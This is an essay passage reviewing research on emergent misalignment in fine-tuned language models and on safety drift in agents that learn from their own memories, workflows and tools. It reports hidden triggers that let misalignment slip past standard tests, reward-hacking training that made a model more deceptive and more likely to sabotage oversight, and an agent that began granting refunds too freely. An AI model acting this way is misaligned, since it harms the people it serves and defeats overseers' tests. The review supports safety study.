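In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security vulnerabilities. The users hadn't asked for vulnerabilities, and the answers didn't mention them. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying it was willing to harm people. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions that the original study had picked because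 they showed interesting behaviour, but 6% on the 48 questions registered in advance.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that it isn't limited to code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on a reasoning model.

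The researchers compared the models' internal activations before and after training and found a pattern associated with toxic characters. Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. This suggests that the training strengthened a type of character the model already contained, which would explain why narrow material has such broad effects.

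An office agent would normally train on correct invoices, so these experiments are a poor guide to how often ordinary fine-tuning goes wrong. Wang and colleagues' more realistic tests gave milder results. Ordinary human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the starting model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent. Training that led a model to cheat on real coding tasks produced no broad misalignment, but it made the model more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The coding result would be more relevant if the recorded bookkeepers had routinely backdated entries.

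Later results differ on how robust the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the open models did in both of their training runs. Those two models had more than 200 billion weights, and susceptibility rose with size. In most cases, a model learned the task before it became misaligned. Stopping early retained 93% of the task skill on average, although in one run the last safe point came at 75%.

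Early stopping works only if the developer's tests can detect the misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* how tests can miss it. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a question mentioned a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

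The same thing happened when the researchers mixed insecure code with harmless conversations. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o looked almost perfectly aligned on the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was instructed to answer as a Python string.

This also weakens an encouraging result from Wang and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 such examples, and cues related to code could still bring the misalignment back. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign a model almost immediately, but this was largely an artefact of response length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the model repeatedly became misaligned and then realigned. They conclude that the whole phenomenon is more brittle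 than earlier work implied.

Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) replace the single misalignment rate with separate scores for eight behaviours, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their benchmark has 3,202 test items. They leave out items that overlap with the training subject, and compare most of the fine-tuned models with copies trained on good answers to the same prompts. Across eight open models and 13 training sets, models with similar overall rates could have very different scores on individual behaviours. They trained each model only once on each set, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Even so, a firm that knows only that its retrained agent is "2% misaligned" can't tell whether to expect rude emails or false entries.

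### Agents whose memories and tools drift

An agent's stored experience can make its behaviour less safe even when every item looks innocent. The Oxford Martin article treats memory as an easier problem than weights, because people can delete a harmful document but can't reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. That advantage depends on someone having identified the document as harmful.

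*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) looked for such drift in agents that change their own weights, memory, tools or workflow. In the memory experiment, a coding agent worked through a standard set of programming problems three times and saved strategies from its attempts. In the workflow experiment, a program spent 20 rounds rearranging the steps by which another agent wrote code, keeping changes that raised the agent's score. The researchers then asked each agent for harmful code. They also tried simple remedies, such as telling the agent to treat memories as references, not rules.

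| What changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | With a safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

One new, seemingly harmless workflow generated three solutions and combined them, but the combining step tended to favour the most detailed solution, which was often the most dangerous one when the request was harmful. Models that trained on tasks they had generated themselves also became less safe, even without harmful training data, and further safety training restored only part of the lost safety.

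An agent in a simulated customer-service job behaved safely until, somewhere between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then suddenly began to offer refunds too freely. The test at each stage had only ten questions, so the exact shape of the change is uncertain, but the mechanism is plausible. The agent had correctly recorded that refunds please customers, but its notes included nothing about the firm's interest in keeping its money.

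Tools could also be unsafe when agents reused them. An agent might write a small program to unpack an archive during a harmless job, then reuse it on an archive built to overwrite system files. Across eight models and 25 such pairs of jobs, agents handled the second job unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. This measures how unsafe the agents' tools and habits were. It doesn't measure drift, because the agents weren't compared with others that wrote each tool afresh.

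*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up with a better control. The researchers let agents collect experience only from harmless web tasks, with the weights fixed, and then gave them harmful ones. To check whether the results were due to longer prompts, they replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful web tasks that the agents carried out.

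| Model | Before | With memories | With extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The loss of safety came from the content of the memories. Zhao and colleagues explain that experience from harmless tasks contains ways to get things done but nothing about when to stop. Giving GPT-4o more memories at a time made it less safe, and none of the seven models they tested recovered as it gathered more experience.

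Some of the effect comes from greater competence. In household simulations, between 18% and 39% of the newly unsafe cases, depending on the model, arose mainly because the memories helped the agent format its commands correctly. The agent had previously failed at the harmful task because it lacked the skill. These cases are as harmful as those caused by lost caution, but a remedy for lost caution wouldn't prevent them.

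Memories of refusals reduced the unsafe behaviour, but they also made agents refuse harmless requests. For the office agent, notes on closing the day's accounts would make it more likely to post a fraudulent invoice, while many records of past frauds might make it reject valid invoices.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) has since introduced a benchmark for one version of this problem, in which an agent saves a skill from an earlier success and reuses it on a task where it is unsafe. A log of every saved skill would help investigators, but the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that a benchmark can record every update and still miss drift, because the criterion that selects the updates may also have changed. For example, if an agent keeps whichever notes customers rate highly, and customers discover that complaints bring refunds, each entry in the log may look reasonable even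 as the agent's behavior drifts.

### Learning centrally and testing each release

Developers can avoid much of this by separating learning from use, as Drexler describes, and releasing each new version only if it passes its tests. Companies already update their models this way, and it means that users again receive what the evaluators tested, as evaluation requires.

Having the developer do the learning, instead of each firm, also changes the break-even calculation, because a job that comes up once for each firm may come up thousands of times for the developer. If 1,000 firms each have one such job, the developer spends 5,000 on learning and saves the firms 25,000 in total. A single laboratory can also afford a better simulator and more careful supervision of failed trials than 1,000 separate offices can.

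The reply is convincing for skills that many customers need and that can wait for the next release. It is less convincing for a skill that only one firm needs, and needs this week, such as entering forty invoices in a particular 1990s accounting program. The tests must also detect what the training has damaged, and the poisoned fish recipes show how a model can pass the standard questions but fail on a slight variation. A developer who knows what was in the training data can write variations that resemble it, but a very large collection may contain a harmful cue that nobody has noticed.

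Freezing the weights is not enough if each copy keeps writing its own notes and tools. The agents in Zhao and colleagues' experiments all had fixed weights. Evaluators would have to test the model with the kind of memory it accumulates after months of work, or the developer would have to freeze the memory too, which would stop the agent from learning on the job. As a compromise, the office could let the agent write notes but have the bookkeeper approve each one before the next session. She would catch an instruction to skip the bank's security check, but she probably wouldn't notice the combined effect of two hundred sensible notes about posting invoices quickly.
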